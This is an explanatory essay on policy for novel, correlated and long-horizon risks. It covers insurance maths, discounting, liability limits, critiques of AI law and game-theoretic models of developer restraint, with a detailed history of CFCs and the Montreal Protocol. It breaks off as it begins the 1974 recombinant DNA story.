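# Policy responses to novel, correlated and long-horizon technological risks

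## The usual tools of risk policy and what they assume

Risk policy is the rules, institutions and contracts that governments, companies and insurers use to limit harm from accidents, products and technologies. Most of it developed in response to hazards that recur every year, such as fires, road crashes and contaminated food. Investigators work out what went wrong, regulators change the rules, and insurers spread the losses that remain. This approach has a good record in transport, food safety and the workplace.

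The usual tools of risk policy assume that harm recurs in a recognisable form, that losses are more or less independent, and that harm follows its cause soon enough for somebody to connect the two and act. Some technologies have broken one or more of these assumptions. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in spray cans and refrigerators, had been on sale for decades before chemists suspected them of thinning the ozone layer. American mortgage securities that investors thought were safe lost their value together in 2007 and 2008. Artificial intelligence (AI) strains all three assumptions because its most capable systems are new, many organisations depend on the same few systems, and some of the feared harms are years away.

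### The ordinary tools

Safety standards usually follow accidents. In 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Two years later the state had a board writing rules for boilers. Such rules work because new boilers resemble old ones, but they offer little guidance on a machine that nobody has yet seen fail.

Testing before sale lets regulators learn about a product's risks before the public uses it. The US Food and Drug Administration bans a new medicine until its maker has shown that it is safe enough, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats reactors in much the same way. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), counts both among the most robust American examples of precaution. But a test can only catch harm that appears while the test is running. Doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol for some three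 decades before physicians in Boston, in 1971, linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters. The cancer appeared when the daughters were young women, too late for a trial of ordinary length to detect.

Incident reporting gathers small failures and near misses so that others can correct the fault before it kills anyone. It assumes that smaller accidents of the same type precede large ones, and that someone records them. For AI, these records are patchy. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

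Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, which compensates the victim and gives others a reason to take care. This works only if a court can trace the harm to a defendant who still exists and can pay. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that harm from AI is hard to trace in this way because courts look for a linear chain of causes, provable negligence or a clear product defect, while an AI system may have several developers in several countries and behave in ways that none of them can fully explain.

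Insurance spreads the losses that the other tools fail to prevent. Rau (2026), in *Climate Risk and Insurance*, compares the houses in a village to coins flipped once a year, where heads means a fire. Nobody can say which house will burn, but with enough houses the number of fires becomes predictable, and a modest reserve covers the bad years. Both the prediction and the reserve depend on the fires being independent of one another.

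### Novel, correlated, systemic and long-horizon risks

A risk is novel when no past accidents are similar enough to help estimate its likelihood or test a remedy. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, they had sound physics but no accident statistics, so they had to base their safety case on calculation.

A correlated risk tends to cause losses for many parties at once because the losses share a cause. In March 2011, an earthquake cut grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the tsunami that followed disabled almost all of the back-up generators together. Spare generators protect a plant well against faults that arise separately. If each of three generators has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand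 chance that a flood disables every generator in the basement they share, the chance of losing all three rises to roughly one in a thousand, and it stays near that level however many more generators the owner puts in that basement.

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, such as finance, fails. The meaning has moved over time. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, trace it from early definitions, which stressed the breakdown of an entire system as against some of its parts, to later work on small disruptions that grow as they pass from one part to the next. The blackout of August 2003 fits both: power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, other lines took up the load and tripped in turn, and some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost their electricity. Correlated losses need no such chain, since one outside cause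 can reach everybody directly, though in practice the two often arrive together. (European AI law uses "systemic risk" in a sense of its own.)

A long-horizon risk causes harm years or decades after the decision that creates it. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, commonly took 20 to 50 years to appear in shipyard workers who breathed asbestos dust in the 1940s. By then, many of their employers had closed.

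A hazard can belong to several of these classes. Tran borrows a scheme from the political scientist Louis Pauly that sorts risks by complexity and by how long a response takes. Private insurers cope best with simple risks, where they can see who has lost what. Nuclear accidents count as simple but slow to put right in Pauly's scheme, and the state often has to back the insurers. Financial crises are complex and fast, and governments tend to improvise. Insurance markets have been least able to absorb risks that are complex and slow, such as environmental decline.

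### Why pooling fails under correlation

The arithmetic is short. Take a pool of N households, each with the same probability p of losing its house in a given year, and let r be the correlation between the losses of any two of them. The organiser of the pool wants to know how far the share of members who lose their houses may stray from p. Adding up the losses gives N variance terms, each equal to p(1 − p), and N(N − 1) covariance terms, each equal to r times p(1 − p). Dividing the sum by N² gives the variance of the average loss:

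p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r] / N

When the correlation r is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, which is why insurance works. The variance never falls below p(1 − p)r if r is above zero. For 1,000 households and a p of 1%, the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points if losses are independent, so in a typical year between 0.7% and 1.3% of members have a loss. If r is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3.16 points, three times the expected loss rate. Raising the membership to a million cuts it to 0.01 points if losses are independent, but only to 3.15 points if r is 0.1.

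One way to picture a correlation of 0.1 is a pool whose members face independent risks in nine years out of ten, while in the tenth either all of them lose or none do. Nobody loses anything in most of those shared years, but in one out of a hundred of them, or about once in a thousand years, everyone does. A manager who reviewed fifty years of accounts would probably see five surprisingly loss-free years and none in which everyone lost. The average loss per member is still 1%, and the manager could not tell from the accounts how large a reserve the pool needs.

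Much smaller correlations can make insurance too expensive to sell, too. Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, modeled an insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim, that must hold its own chance of insolvency to 0.5%. If claims are independent, it has to charge 1.26 times the expected loss. A correlation of 0.001 raises the multiple to 1.85, and one of 0.01 raises it to 3.58. A cautious homeowner facing a total loss would accept the first price if the house made up between about 38% and 99% of her wealth. At the second price the range narrows to between 76% and 98%, and at the third nobody buys. The model is crude because it allows no partial cover. It also treats the insurer's total claims as roughly normally distributed, which understates the capital needed when losses cluster in the extremes. But it undercuts the common view that people who go without disaster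 insurance must be misjudging the odds.

Correlations of this size are easy to miss. In American flood insurance claims, Kousky and Cooke found an average correlation of 0.04 between two randomly chosen counties, and for 91% of pairs the correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average correlation between the total claims of two separate groups of 100 counties was 0.23, and for groups of 500 it was 0.71. An insurer that compared its markets only in pairs would have seen little cause for concern. The supposedly safe slices of the mortgage securities of 2008 had a similar hidden weakness.

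### Harm that lies far off

Governments that weigh the costs and benefits of a rule generally give a future loss less weight than a present one. They divide the loss by (1 + d) raised to the number of years until it occurs, where d is the discount rate. The usual justification is that money can earn a return in the meantime. At 7%, a billion dollars lost in 50 years counts as about $34 million today, because $34 million invested at that rate would grow to a billion by then. At 2%, the same loss counts as about $370 million. A safeguard that costs $100 million now and is certain to prevent the loss would therefore be worth buying at 2% but not at 7%.

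The United States has changed its guidance on discount rates and then changed it back. From 2003, Circular A-4, the White House guidance on how federal agencies analyse regulations, called for using both 7% and 3%. A revision in November 2023 replaced these with a single rate of 2%. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the revision also introduced lower rates for distant effects, with the rate falling from 2.0% for effects up to 2079 to 1.1% for the most distant ones. President Trump then revoked the revision by executive order and restored the 2003 version, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* dates this change to February 2025.

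Uncertainty about the right discount rate is a respectable argument for the falling rates. Suppose the right rate over the next century is either 1% or 7%, and nobody knows which. A loss of a billion dollars in 100 years is then worth either $370 million or about $1 million today, which averages $185 million. That corresponds to a steady rate of about 1.7%, far below the midpoint of 4%. As the harm gets further away, the effective rate approaches the lowest rate that anybody thinks plausible. This doesn't help with a novel risk, because the analyst has no loss figure to discount.

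Delay has a second drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify the effort. By the time they do, factories, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Writers on AI policy often add the pacing problem, which is that legal institutions are structurally slow compared with technical change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats this as making the Collingridge dilemma worse.

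*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as hopeless, which most people who cite him leave out. He advised worrying less about forecasting and more about staying able to correct mistakes. Genus and Stirling list the means he proposed, including keeping several technical options open, designing systems that tolerate error and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. For example, a network of many small plants is easier to change than a few very large ones with specialised infrastructure. Following this advice costs money, because large plants are often cheaper to run and somebody has to pay for the options that turn out to be unnecessary. The money also has to be spent when the evidence is thinnest and discounting shrinks the benefit most.

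### The firm that cannot pay

Liability is a weak deterrent against the largest harms, even when their causes can be traced, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company with $5 billion in assets runs a process with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $5 million. A safeguard that removed the danger for $20 million a year would be excellent value for society but a poor investment for the company. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof because it can't pay for all the damage it might cause.

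Compulsory insurance is the standard answer, and it works well for ordinary hazards because the insurer has its own reasons to inspect the plant. It fails if the disaster would ruin the insurer too. Tran notes that for nuclear accidents, private insurance covers damage up to a ceiling, beyond which the state may have to act as reinsurer of last resort.

British energy retail shows how thin capital and correlated losses combine. Before the autumn of 2021, about 70 suppliers sold gas and electricity to households. Many sold at fixed prices, and many had only partly hedged against a rise in the wholesale price. One of them, Avro Energy, had about £3 million in assets. When wholesale gas prices quadrupled, every supplier faced the same loss, and by February 2022 some 30 had failed. The owners had kept the profits from calmer years, but the regulator spread the cost of the failures, which Rau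 puts at about £100 a year for each household, over everyone's bills.

### Two criticisms of AI law

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) applies much of this to AI. A black swan, a term popularized by Nassim Taleb, is an event of extreme impact that few people predict but that seems explainable in hindsight. Kolt argues that developers will underinvest in preventing such events because they are racing one another and bear only a fraction of the resulting harm. A company that slows down to make its system safer may fall behind. If an AI coding tool writes insecure software, the users of that software suffer most, and each may lose too little to sue, even though their total losses could exceed what any single company or insurer can pay.

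Kolt argued that American and European lawmakers had concentrated on immediate harms such as biased decisions and left gaps around general-purpose systems, deliberate misuse and slow damage to political institutions. That judgement concerned drafts of the EU's AI Act, and the final law did add duties for general-purpose models. Kolt's remedies have held up better. One is to combine regulatory strategies that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, much as an investor diversifies a portfolio. Another is to give more weight to worst cases when comparing costs and benefits. Kolt draws on Cass Sunstein's account of the maximin rule, which picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein considers the rule a poor guide in general but useful where nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes. But inaction has worst cases too. A regulation that delays a dangerous system might also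 delay a cure or a defence, and maximin provides no way to decide which imagined disasters to consider.

Kaminski approaches the subject from the individual's perspective. She argues that when lawmakers chose to treat the harms of AI as risks, they took on habits from environmental and product regulation. One is to fix a technology so that people can use it, without seriously asking whether they should use it at all. Another is to favour what can be measured. In an example Kaminski takes from the legal scholar Daniel Farber, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to consider terrorist attacks on reactors because it could not quantify them.

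Numbers can also hide decisions. Regulators converting animal studies of carcinogens into limits for people settled on a factor of one hundred. The factor looked scientific but was largely a judgement about how much caution to apply, and few outsiders were in a position to question it. Kaminski adds that risk regulation handles unforeseen dangers badly and seldom compensates the people it fails to protect. Lawsuits reveal new information about harm, and without them a regulator can go on enforcing rules that no longer fit. Keeping the rules flexible is also risky, because the regulated industry may end up steering the changes. She still thinks risk regulation may suit AI well enough, and concedes that American tort law would miss many of the harms in question.

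Kolt and Kaminski both see the draft AI Act as product-safety law, but they disagree about its flaws. Kolt finds it too individualistic because it is built around injury to single consumers and overlooks society-wide damage. Kaminski finds that it deals almost entirely with systems and gives the people affected by them no rights of their own. They may both be right. Product-safety law tests whether a product is fit for sale, which covers neither a person wrongly refused a job by a machine nor the failure of a thousand firms that rely on the same model.

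### Restraint between rivals

A developer that takes a danger seriously can hold back the development or release of a technology it could build or sell, without waiting for the law to require it. Whether this restraint makes sense depends on its rivals, and game theory has two simple models of the choice. In each, two rivals, A and B, decide once, without seeing each other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

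In the first game, racing always pays:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A by one point whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because A still gains by racing when it is certain that B will restrain.

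In the second game the lone racer gets only 2:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by restraining if B restrains, and by racing if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither side gains by switching alone. If B restrains with probability q, A's expected payoff is 3q from restraining and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so restraining is better when q is above one half. The worse it is to be the only developer restraining, the higher this threshold.

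Both tables describe a collective action problem, in which all would gain if everyone held back, but each gains by not holding back or fears that others won't. In the first game, somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by fining whoever races more than one point. In the second, the rivals mainly need reasons to believe each other. A conditional commitment, a promise to take a stated step such as pausing if a stated danger sign appears, can provide one if the rival can check that the promise is being kept. Disagreements about whether AI companies could slow down are often about which table describes their situation, which depends on how much the winner of a race would gain if the technology proved as dangerous as some of its makers say.

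If the rivals in the first game meet repeatedly, and each answers a betrayal by racing from then on, a betrayer gains one point at once and loses two in every later round. Restraint is then worthwhile for anyone who values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But this holds only if each side can see what the other is doing and expects another round. A company that believes the first to build some system will win permanently doesn't expect another round, so the threat of future losses won't deter it.

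## CFCs and the ozone layer, 1974 to 2026

By 1996, rival chemical companies in the richer countries had stopped making CFCs for almost all uses, although the chemicals sold well and did no direct harm to the people who handled them. Governments had agreed on the first international cuts in 1987, when scientists still disagreed about what was destroying ozone over Antarctica.

### A product that passed its tests

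CFCs are small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors developed them in 1928 for refrigerators, which then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* recounts that these older refrigerants were flammable, corrosive and toxic, sometimes fatally. CFCs seemed to be a safe alternative. The chemical company DuPont sold them as Freon and later found that they were also an ideal propellant. By 1968, annual sales of aerosol cans that used CFCs had reached 2.3 billion.

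James Lovelock, a British chemist, was the first scientist to track CFCs through the open air. In the early 1970s he found traces of them over the Atlantic with a detector he had invented, and in 1973 he wrote in *Nature* that their presence posed "no conceivable hazard". According to Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*, he later found this statement to be completely wrong. Also in 1973, Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and Mario Molina, a young researcher in his group, began to ask what eventually happens to CFCs, which react with almost nothing. Rowland recalls in The Scientist's *Atmospheric Chemistry* that they soon worked out an average survival time of 50 to 150 years.

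CFCs do not dissolve in rain or break down in the lower atmosphere, so over several years air currents carry them into the stratosphere. There they meet short-wave ultraviolet light, which the ozone layer keeps from reaching the ground, and the light splits off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Two reactions involving chlorine turn one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom is left unchanged and can repeat the process. According to lecture notes from Columbia University, each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts reaches the ground.

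Ordinary product testing could not have revealed that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Toxicologists test a chemical on animals and engineers test whether it burns, and CFCs did well in both tests because they are so inert. Being inert also lets them last long enough to reach the stratosphere. The damage depends on the total amount in the world's air, so tests on single cans would have shown nothing. Liability and insurance could not have helped much either, since nobody with skin cancer can show whose refrigerator was responsible, and ozone loss affects everyone on Earth at once.

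### From a calculation to a measurement

Molina and Rowland published their argument in *Nature* in June 1974. They had measured how CFCs absorb ultraviolet light, and other chemists had measured the main reactions. Nobody had yet observed the chlorine cycle in the stratosphere or any loss of ozone. After fuller calculations in 1975, they estimated that CFCs had so far reduced ozone by about 1%, too little to distinguish from natural variation, and would eventually reduce it by 15 to 20% if emissions continued at the same rate. Manufacturers objected that this was only a model.

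American consumers started to give up aerosols before any federal rule, and S.C. Johnson, a large maker of household sprays, announced in 1975 that it would drop CFCs. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences backed the theory that CFCs deplete ozone. Its best estimate of the eventual ozone loss was about 7%, with a range of 2 to 20%, and it advised the government to wait up to two years before regulating. Federal agencies then banned CFCs as propellants in nearly all aerosols from late 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The bans were cheap because hydrocarbon propellants and pump sprays cost no more than CFCs. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, foams and electronics cleaning, and regulators did not restrict those uses.

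The case for restricting CFCs beyond the aerosol ban then seemed to weaken. As chemists remeasured the reaction rates, the Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose to about 16% in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9% in 1982 and to between 2 and 4% in 1984. Meanwhile, world CFC production had started to grow again. In 1984, an observer could reasonably have concluded that the aerosol ban was a response to an exaggerated threat.

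In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research and sharing data but did not restrict any chemical. During the negotiations, each side had proposed the controls that would cost it least. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a ban on CFCs in aerosols, which they already had at home. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, set well above what its factories were producing.

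Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 by 1984. One hundred Dobson units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure (NOAA, 2026). No model had predicted such a decline. NASA's satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

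Scientists now agreed that the ozone loss was real but disagreed about its cause. Some blamed chlorine, others a change in the winds, and others the solar cycle. The explanation that survived begins with the polar vortex, a ring of strong winds around Antarctica in winter and spring. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN body that serves the ozone treaties, the vortex traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere, and these clouds amplify the destruction. Chlorine that would otherwise stay in harmless compounds reacts on the surfaces of the cloud particles and becomes available to attack ozone when sunlight returns. The models had omitted these surface reactions. In August and September 1987, measurements from research aircraft flown into the hole from southern Chile showed that ozone dropped sharply just where chlorine monoxide rose.

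### The Montreal Protocol and its later cuts

The Montreal Protocol opened for signature on 16 September 1987, before results from those flights had been published. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later wrote that negotiators had based their case on the global models and set the unexplained hole aside. But the hole had alarmed the public and made the low estimates of 1984 harder to trust.

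The treaty's first limits covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Richer countries promised to freeze their consumption of the CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut it to 80% of those levels from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Poorer countries that used little could wait ten years. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials could calculate it from factory and customs records without inspecting every business that used the chemicals.

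A halving was too little to bring the amount of CFCs in the air down. Suppose the world emits E tonnes a year of a gas whose molecules last T years on average. After t years of steady emissions the atmosphere holds

E × T × (1 − e^(−t/T))

and it removes 1/T of that amount each year. With T at 100 years, roughly the figure for CFC-12, and 30 years of steady emissions, the air holds about 26 years' worth of emissions and removes about 0.26 E a year. Halving emissions leaves 0.5 E still going in, so the stock keeps growing. Holding it level takes a cut of about 74%. Even after a complete stop, about 60% of the gas would remain 50 years later.

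The negotiators had allowed for changes of this kind. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the result binds everyone, including those who voted against it. The original rule also required the majority to represent at least half of the members' consumption of the controlled chemicals; since 1990 it has had to include majorities of both richer and poorer countries. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country ratifies separately. The members used both routes as the evidence grew stronger. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern mid-latitudes, where most of the signatories' citizens lived.

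| Meeting | CFC limit for richer countries | CFC limit for poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | half of 1986 levels from 1998 | a similar cut, ten years later |
| London, 1990 | complete phase-out by 2000 | complete phase-out by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | complete phase-out by 1996 | complete phase-out by 2010 |

### DuPont's promise

DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, told Congress in 1974 and newspaper readers in 1975 that it would stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs could not be used without a threat to health. It did not specify how much evidence it would require or name an outside judge. For more than a decade the company found the evidence insufficient, and around 1980 it cut back its research on substitutes because nobody would pay more for a replacement while CFCs were legal and cheap.

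DuPont's position started to shift in 1986. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to act on CFCs, and the settlement obliged the agency to decide on new rules. American producers now faced the prospect of limits at home that their European rivals would escape, whereas an international agreement would bind both. That September, DuPont announced its support for international limits. It had also concluded that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

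DuPont supported limits on CFCs but was not yet willing to stop making them. When three senators asked the company early in March 1988 to honour its old promise, its chairman refused, saying that the science did not justify drastic reductions. The scientific panel reported on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would end production.

Historians disagree about how much self-interest explains DuPont's change of position. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. The substitutes would sell at several times the price, and few companies had the chemical expertise and capital to make them, so a phase-out might improve DuPont's position. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans had planned this from the start. But DuPont scaled back its research on substitutes in 1980, which it would hardly have done if it had them ready to sell. The company seems to have resisted regulation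 while it could, then worked to have its competitors regulated too.

### How trade rules changed the choice

The Montreal Protocol bound only its members, so CFC factories could have moved to countries outside it. To prevent this, the treaty banned members from buying CFCs from non-members, and later from selling to them. It also provided for bans on importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. It raised the possibility of restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which members eventually judged impractical.

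The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade restrictions changed each country's incentive to join. A country might otherwise have done best to stay out and benefit from the ozone layer that others paid to protect, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but the restrictions made staying out costly once enough of its trading partners had joined.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, 101 similar countries each decide whether to join an agreement to replace their CFCs. Each country that joins pays 3, and its cuts give all 101 countries, members or not, a benefit of 1 in better ozone protection. If all joined, each would gain 101 − 3 = 98. But whatever the others do, a country is 2 worse off if it joins than if it stays out, so none joins.

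Now add a trade ban that costs a country 0.05 for every trading partner on the other side of the line. Let k be the number of the other 100 countries that have joined. By joining, a country loses 0.05 × (100 − k) in trade with non-members. By staying out it loses 0.05 × k in trade with members. Joining is better if

1 − 3 − 0.05 × (100 − k) > −0.05 × k

which holds when k is above 70. Below that number the ban hurts a new member more than it helps, because most of its customers are still outside. Above it, each country that joins makes it costlier for the rest to stay out.

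The minimum participation rule helped the Montreal Protocol through the risky early stage, when few countries had joined. The protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it, which in practice required the United States and most of the European Community. A government could therefore sign without fear that only its own companies would face restrictions, and members already made up most of the market by the time the trade bans applied. The negotiators did not calculate a tipping point, but the threshold they chose was high enough to serve the same purpose.

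Payments helped bring in the largest poorer countries, which trade pressure could not easily do. China and India, which had huge home markets and planned to put refrigerators in many more kitchens, declined to sign in 1987. In London in 1990, the richer members set up the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics to members and was more exposed to the trade bans, also joined in 1992. The fund still operates, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over.

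Barrett's account of how the trade bans shaped countries' choice to join is persuasive, but the size of the effect is hard to establish. Members hardly ever had to enforce the bans, which could mean either that the threat worked or that it wasn't needed. In the same years, substitutes became cheaper, the evidence of harm grew stronger and the fund started to pay, all of which may also have led countries to join.

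### The results

The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, in which production of CFCs and similar chemicals grew by 3% a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980. By 2065 it had lost two-thirds, and summer sunlight at the latitude of Washington burned skin in about five minutes. This is an extreme case, since some governments would surely have acted once the losses became obvious. But CFCs last so long that a treaty signed in 2020 would have come too late to prevent decades of severe damage.

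Cheating did happen. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Slow leaks from old buildings and refrigerators could not easily explain the rise.

A growing difference in CFC-11 levels between the hemispheres first indicated that the source was in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 rose together with other industrial gases when the wind came from eastern Asia. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined readings from stations on Jeju, in South Korea, and Hateruma, in Japan, with weather models that traced the path of the polluted air. They found an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year from eastern China,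 mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile telephoned and visited Chinese foam makers, several of whom admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019, global emissions were back near their earlier level.

The episode is good evidence that outsiders can enforce a ban on a chemical by sampling the air. But six years passed between the start of the rise and its publication, and the stations traced only about half of the rise because most of the world's industrial regions have no monitor nearby. In November 2026 the members discussed new stations, particularly in the Global South, and again failed to reach a decision. They are also still trying to explain why the air contains more HFC-23 than countries' reports account for. HFC-23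 is a powerful greenhouse gas that some chemical plants give off as a by-product.

The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if countries keep their current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Scientists have released the executive summary of the next edition, and the full volume is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

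The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) reported that the Antarctic hole of 2025 was among the five weakest since 1992. In 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. Newman, quoted by NOAA, estimated that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000.

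The Montreal Protocol's limits do not apply to ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock for other products, such as plastics. Negotiators had assumed that only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape and that this use would decline, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found both assumptions wrong. They project a leakage rate of 3.6% (International Institute of Refrigeration, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*). MIT reports that, if nothing changes, the ozone layer would return to 1980 conditions in 2073 instead of 2066 in their central projection. Total emissions would still fall until the middle of the century.

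Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many uses. They do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases, so members added them to the treaty in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

### Do early warnings mostly turn out to be false?

The CFC case could make early action look better than it is, because people remember the warnings that came true, and a policy of acting early might also have banned many harmless things. Hansen and Tickner tried to count such mistakes in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in a 2013 volume for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature and asked experts on regulation for cases that critics had presented as false alarms, and found 88. They then checked whether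 a government had acted in each case, and whether later evidence had shown the risk to be absent or minor.

Only four of the 88 cases were false alarms that governments had acted on. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccine seems to have caused several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disorder. Regulators moved against the sweetener saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer, through a process that turned out not to occur in humans. The other two were restrictions on irradiated food, as far as they concerned consumers' health, and the response to a blight of American maize in the early 1970s. In most of the other 84 cases, the risk proved real, the evidence was still unsettled, or the alarm had never led to regulation.

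Four in 88 is about 5%, but the share of all early actions that prove mistaken could be higher or lower. Estimating it would require a list of every early action, including those nobody argued about afterwards. Hansen and Tickner began with cases that critics had chosen, which should have made genuine false alarms easier to find. However, they did not count a case as false while its evidence remained unsettled, and the evidence on a harmless chemical can remain unsettled for decades because nobody can prove a complete absence of risk. Forgotten restrictions on harmless products would also be missing from anyone's list. The review shows that the best-known examples of false alarms are mostly poor ones, but regulators cannot use it to estimate how likely the next warning is to be true.

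### An unusually easy case

Few other hazards have so many features that make regulation easier. A small number of chemical companies in rich countries made most of the world's CFCs, which were a minor part of their sales. Governments could start cheaply with aerosols. One family of chemicals caused most of the damage, and these chemicals stay in the air so long that scientists can detect emissions from factories on other continents in air sampled on a remote mountain.

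The United States, the country with the most influence, also stood to gain far more from the protocol than it would spend. Barrett cites EPA estimates that the protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. If the United States had cut CFCs alone, the estimated benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. These estimates depend on the value the EPA put on a life and on how it discounted deaths far in the future, but no plausible change to either would bring the benefits down to the level of the costs. The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, therefore had good reason to cut its use even if its rivals did not, and could concentrate on persuading them to join.

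Luck also played a part. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone about a hundred times as effectively as chlorine, atom for atom. He added that if industry had used bromine instead of chlorine in its refrigerants and sprays, the world would have faced an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it.

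## Gene splicing in 1975 and mirror life since 2024

In July 1974, a month after Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs, eleven American biologists published a warning about gene-splicing experiments that they and their colleagues were planning. They had no accident to cite, and the dangers they feared turned out to be mostly small. In December 2024, another group of scientists warned against building mirror life, meaning organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. Nobody has made such an organism, so the 2024 warning is much harder to check.

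### The letter of July 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA with enzymes and joining pieces from different species. To copy it they usually put it into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a tumour virus when a colleague, Robert Pollack, pointed out that it might get into *E. coli*. Berg stopped the work because he could not be certain his staff were safe. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had given *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg.

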